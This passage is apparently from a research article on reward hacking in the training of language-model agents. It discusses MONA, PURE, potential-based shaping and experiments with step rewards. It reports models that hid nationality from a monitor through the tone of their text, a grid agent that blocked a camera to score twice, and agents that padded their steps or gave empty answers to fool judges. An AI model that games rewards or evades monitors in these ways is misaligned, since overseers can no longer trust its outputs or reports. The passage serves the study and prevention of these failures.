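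The second environment involves loan applications. The model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based only on the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicts the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of it. The rewritten applications conveyed nationality through their tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance. More generally, penalising a model's visible reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions.

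In the third, an agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original project's published data, that the ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes. The MONA agent never did, and it completed the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

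These results support the mechanism, but the two language-model tasks had only two steps each. The grid episodes could last 50 steps, but the approval came from an exact calculation of what a well-behaved agent would achieve, which nobody can do for a software repair.

### What the supervisor has to foresee

MONA's main drawback is that the agent learns only strategies whose value the supervisor can predict. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder, so a supervisor would not have approved it. In the export task, a supervisor who does not foresee the deletion at call 41 will see little value in copying the old files at call 3.

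This cost disappears with perfect foresight. If the approval equals the value of each resulting situation under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If the approval equals the value under an expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and fix most reward hacking.

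Supervisors could score steps more accurately by looking at what happened afterwards, but this removes the protection. In its loan task, the MONA paper also tested scoring each summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The hidden use of nationality returned, because summaries that leaked it led to better results. VinePPO and Math-Shepherd score steps in the same way, by running continuations from each step and checking how they end. Judges trained on final results, such as those in the two AgentPRM methods, do so indirectly. MONA's safety argument therefore does not cover most of the step scores that researchers now use to train agents.

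A judge that predicts approval could be a compromise. Heath trained judges to predict whether an action belonged to intended or hacking behaviour, and used the difference as the reward. The best run had no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent may have learned too little to hack or to do the task as intended.

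In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes agrees that cutting off later rewards removes one incentive to seek power in the real world, but expects a severe drawback in capable systems. The agent would care only about how its next step looks to an auditor, who might have to do about as much work as repeating the project so far to judge a step that depends on a long history. This is a serious problem by the 400th tool call, given how often judges miss the decisive step in much shorter logs. Byrnes also expects the explanations given with each step to become manipulative, and false where the auditor cannot check them. He considers this much less dangerous than an agent that seeks outside influence, but notes that an agent could still acquire unintended long-term goals.

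### Sums, minimums and padded attempts

When training adds step scores together, an agent can raise its total by adding steps that look safe. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, regard this addition as the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum. If step *w* has the lowest score in an attempt of *n* steps, the two rules give step *t* the following credit, before subtracting a baseline:

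Sum: G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_n

Minimum: G_t = r_w if t ≤ w, and G_t = 0 if t > w

The table applies both rules to a shortened export attempt with invented scores.

| Step | Judge's score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the error log | +0.4 | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| 2. List the folder | +0.4 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| 3. Open the configuration file | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
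| 4. Write the wrong date format | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| 5. Run the script | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |

The total score is 0.7, but it rises to 1.9 if the agent lists three more folders at 0.4 each. That is higher than the total for a correct repair, which is 1.6 from step scores of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Extra steps cannot raise the minimum step score, which stays at −0.6 for the padded failure and is 0.1 for the correct repair, so using the minimum ranks the correct repair higher.

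But the minimum still rewards stopping early. An agent that quits after step 3 has a minimum of 0.4, higher than the correct repair's 0.1. Something similar happened in PURE's training experiments on maths problems. With the minimum as the only reward, training remained stable for over 200 steps, but around training step 270 the model began to produce empty or irrelevant answers such as "Thank you." The process reward model gave these answers high scores because it rated each step without any indication that nothing would follow.

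Training with the sum collapsed much sooner, at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five maths benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. Also rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems did not delay the collapse. With the minimum, a model trained on the same mixture of rewards scored 53.3 at its best checkpoint, compared with 49.3 for step scores alone and 48.3 for final answers alone. Rewarding final answers therefore helped to prevent exploitation, but not enough to offset the sum's strong incentive for it.

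Adding step scores becomes riskier as trajectories get longer. Three hundred calls at 0.4 each total 120, which overwhelms a final reward of 1. Using the minimum step score avoids this growth but is sensitive to false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps will flag at least one step in 99.4% of flawless 100-step attempts. If those flags score as low as real errors, the minimum will hardly distinguish success from failure. PURE's experiments used no tools, so they did not test this.

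### Rewards that cancel along a trajectory

An older result identifies step rewards that padding cannot exploit. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, begin with any function Φ(s), called a *potential*, which might estimate how close a situation is to the goal. The added reward for moving from one situation to the next is

F_t = γ · Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)

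Over three steps, with later rewards discounted as usual, these additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so after T steps only γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the potential is zero wherever an attempt can end, the total is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every attempt from that starting point. The additions therefore move feedback to earlier steps but cannot change which policy is best.

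Suppose γ is 1 and the export task's potential rises from 0 to 0.4 when the agent reads the live settings, and to 0.7 when it corrects the script. These steps earn +0.4 and +0.3, and ending the attempt earns −0.7. An agent that undoes and repeats the correction earns −0.3 and then +0.3. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps in a loop can still earn positive rewards, but that no policy can raise its total by looping.

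Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some task, unless we know more about the task. Many step scores for agents lack this protection:

- A judge's vote of +1 for a good step, as in OpenClaw-RL, is not a difference between potentials. Two harmless calls that lead back to the same situation can earn +2.
- A one-time bonus for a milestone cannot accumulate, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that it can still change which trajectories are preferable. The same paper warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts or a delayed ending.
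- A progress score that the agent keeps at the end breaks the zero-ending condition. In the example, a failed attempt that stops after the correction would keep 0.7. TRACE's one-step credits cancel in the middle of an attempt but have this kind of remainder.

Scores based on changes in estimated value, as in VinePPO, have the right form if the actual result replaces the last estimate. The intermediate estimates cancel when the scores are added up, leaving the actual result minus the first estimate. Standardising the scores separately at each step number, a common practice in group-based training, would break this cancellation.

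Even when step rewards have the right form, training can go wrong before it reaches the best policy. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) explains that PPO learns from rescaled rewards over short stretches rather than the exact total for a whole attempt. In one grid world, the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and lava ends the attempt. Stepping into the lava resets the negative potential to zero, so halfway to the goal it earns about +0.5, while the best step forward earns about +0.12. The paper therefore predicts more deaths early in training. A software agent could similarly be rewarded for giving up if its potential were minus the amount of work remaining.

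Under the theorem, shaping also preserves any flaw in the final reward. If editing the tests is the easiest way to make them pass, it is still the easiest way after shaping.

### Agents that exploited step rewards

The clearest measurements from long tool use come from Zhao, Cao and Hu's *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026). They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers, using a shell and eight media tools. One version learned from the final result alone. A second added a language model's score for each turn, with a fixed weight of 0.5. A third used the same weight for 20 updates, reduced it to zero over the next ten, and learned from the final result alone for the last 20 of its 50 updates. The last two columns give scores between 0 and 1. Fine Cut, which covers sound and transitions, was the longest type of task.

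| Training | Tool calls | Attempts that hit a limit | Fine Cut | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 1.5% | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Final result only | 52.2 | 0.3% | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Step scores, fixed weight | 165.8 | 44.1% | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Step scores, reduced to zero | 99.5 | 6.2% | 0.293 | 0.447 |

The agent trained with the fixed weight made more than three times as many calls as the one trained on final results. Late in training, it kept inspecting footage and often ran out of budget before delivering anything. Its process reward continued to rise while its outcome reward fell.

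This agent went wrong without accumulating step scores. Each turn's process reward depends only on that turn's own score, compared with the same turn in other rollouts. No later step scores flow back, so PURE's minimum would not help. Cutting off later rewards, as MONA does, would not be enough either. The judge is at fault because it keeps approving another look at the footage, which can seem reasonable each time, without considering the remaining budget. Judges' tendency to label neutral steps as correct makes this padding more likely.

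Step scores nevertheless helped on Fine Cut, even at the fixed weight, and reducing their weight to zero during training gave the best overall result. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an earlier algorithm, PIES, that also shrinks its added rewards during training so that only the original objective applies by the end. But an agent can keep habits it learned from a reward after that reward is removed. The third agent still made almost twice as many calls as the one trained on final results. Zhao and colleagues also saw the fixed-weight run go wrong before they chose when to reduce the weight. This approach requires an outcome measure reliable enough to reveal the problem.

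Other experiments produced related behaviour:

- In *ScalePRM* (2025), models solving maths problems split simple operations into needless sub-steps, which raised the share of steps judged correct. Some also appended an already solved problem to a failed answer and received full marks.
- *OpenReward* (2025) trains judges that use tools to check long answers. It rewards their tool use only when the final judgment is correct. Without that condition the judges searched too much, and with final rewards alone they searched too little.
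- In *S1-VL* (2026), a model that works with images received full marks for tool use when it made no calls, and learned never to use its tools. A bonus for making at least one call fixed this.

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025), training with a process reward for each turn collapsed after 30 steps. The paper attributes the collapse to reward hacking, which DeepSeek also gave as its reason for abandoning process reward models, but a collapse alone does not establish the cause.

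Some developers build in defences from the start. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes a reward for matching the calls in a reference solution. Extra calls could only increase the number of matches, so the method penalises excess calls. But the matching ignores argument values, so a call that sets the wrong date format would still receive full credit.

In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent could rerun the same test command several times to convince a judge that it had tried repeated fixes. Their checks for repeated or empty commands only subtract reward, so the agent cannot gain reward from them by making extra calls. They also limit the weight of the judge's stage scores, so a failed rollout with perfect stage scores gets −0.8 and a successful one with a failed stage gets +0.5. But when every rollout in a group fails, the stage scores count at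 full strength, like SWE-TRACE's rubric scores, and the agent has the most to gain from misleading the judge.

### Final results are targets too

Models can still exploit rewards without step rewards. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often tool-using agents hack their rewards. It cites earlier findings that models trained on harmless-looking hacks can go on to use new hacks, and sometimes to behave harmfully in unrelated ways. In PURE's experiments, a separate run collapsed within five updates after the answer checker began accepting long, repetitive solutions as correct.

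Outcome rewards can also lead to needless calls. According to *TACO* (2026), agents trained almost entirely on outcomes tend to call their tools too often. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes research agents rewarded only for format and answers. These agents make correctly formatted calls and give correct answers, but their reasoning ignores what the tools returned. In the trailer experiment, however, training on final results reduced the number of calls, so the step scores probably caused the increase.

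Step rewards give an agent more chances to find a flaw in the scoring, but a flaw can go unnoticed for longer under a final reward. Using both helps only if they can disagree. Chen and colleagues warn that the step signals used for training and evaluation may share the same assumptions about progress. The trailer experiment used different models for the process and outcome scores, though both came from Google. With the process judge alone, the researchers would have seen the process reward rise and could have concluded that the agent was improving.
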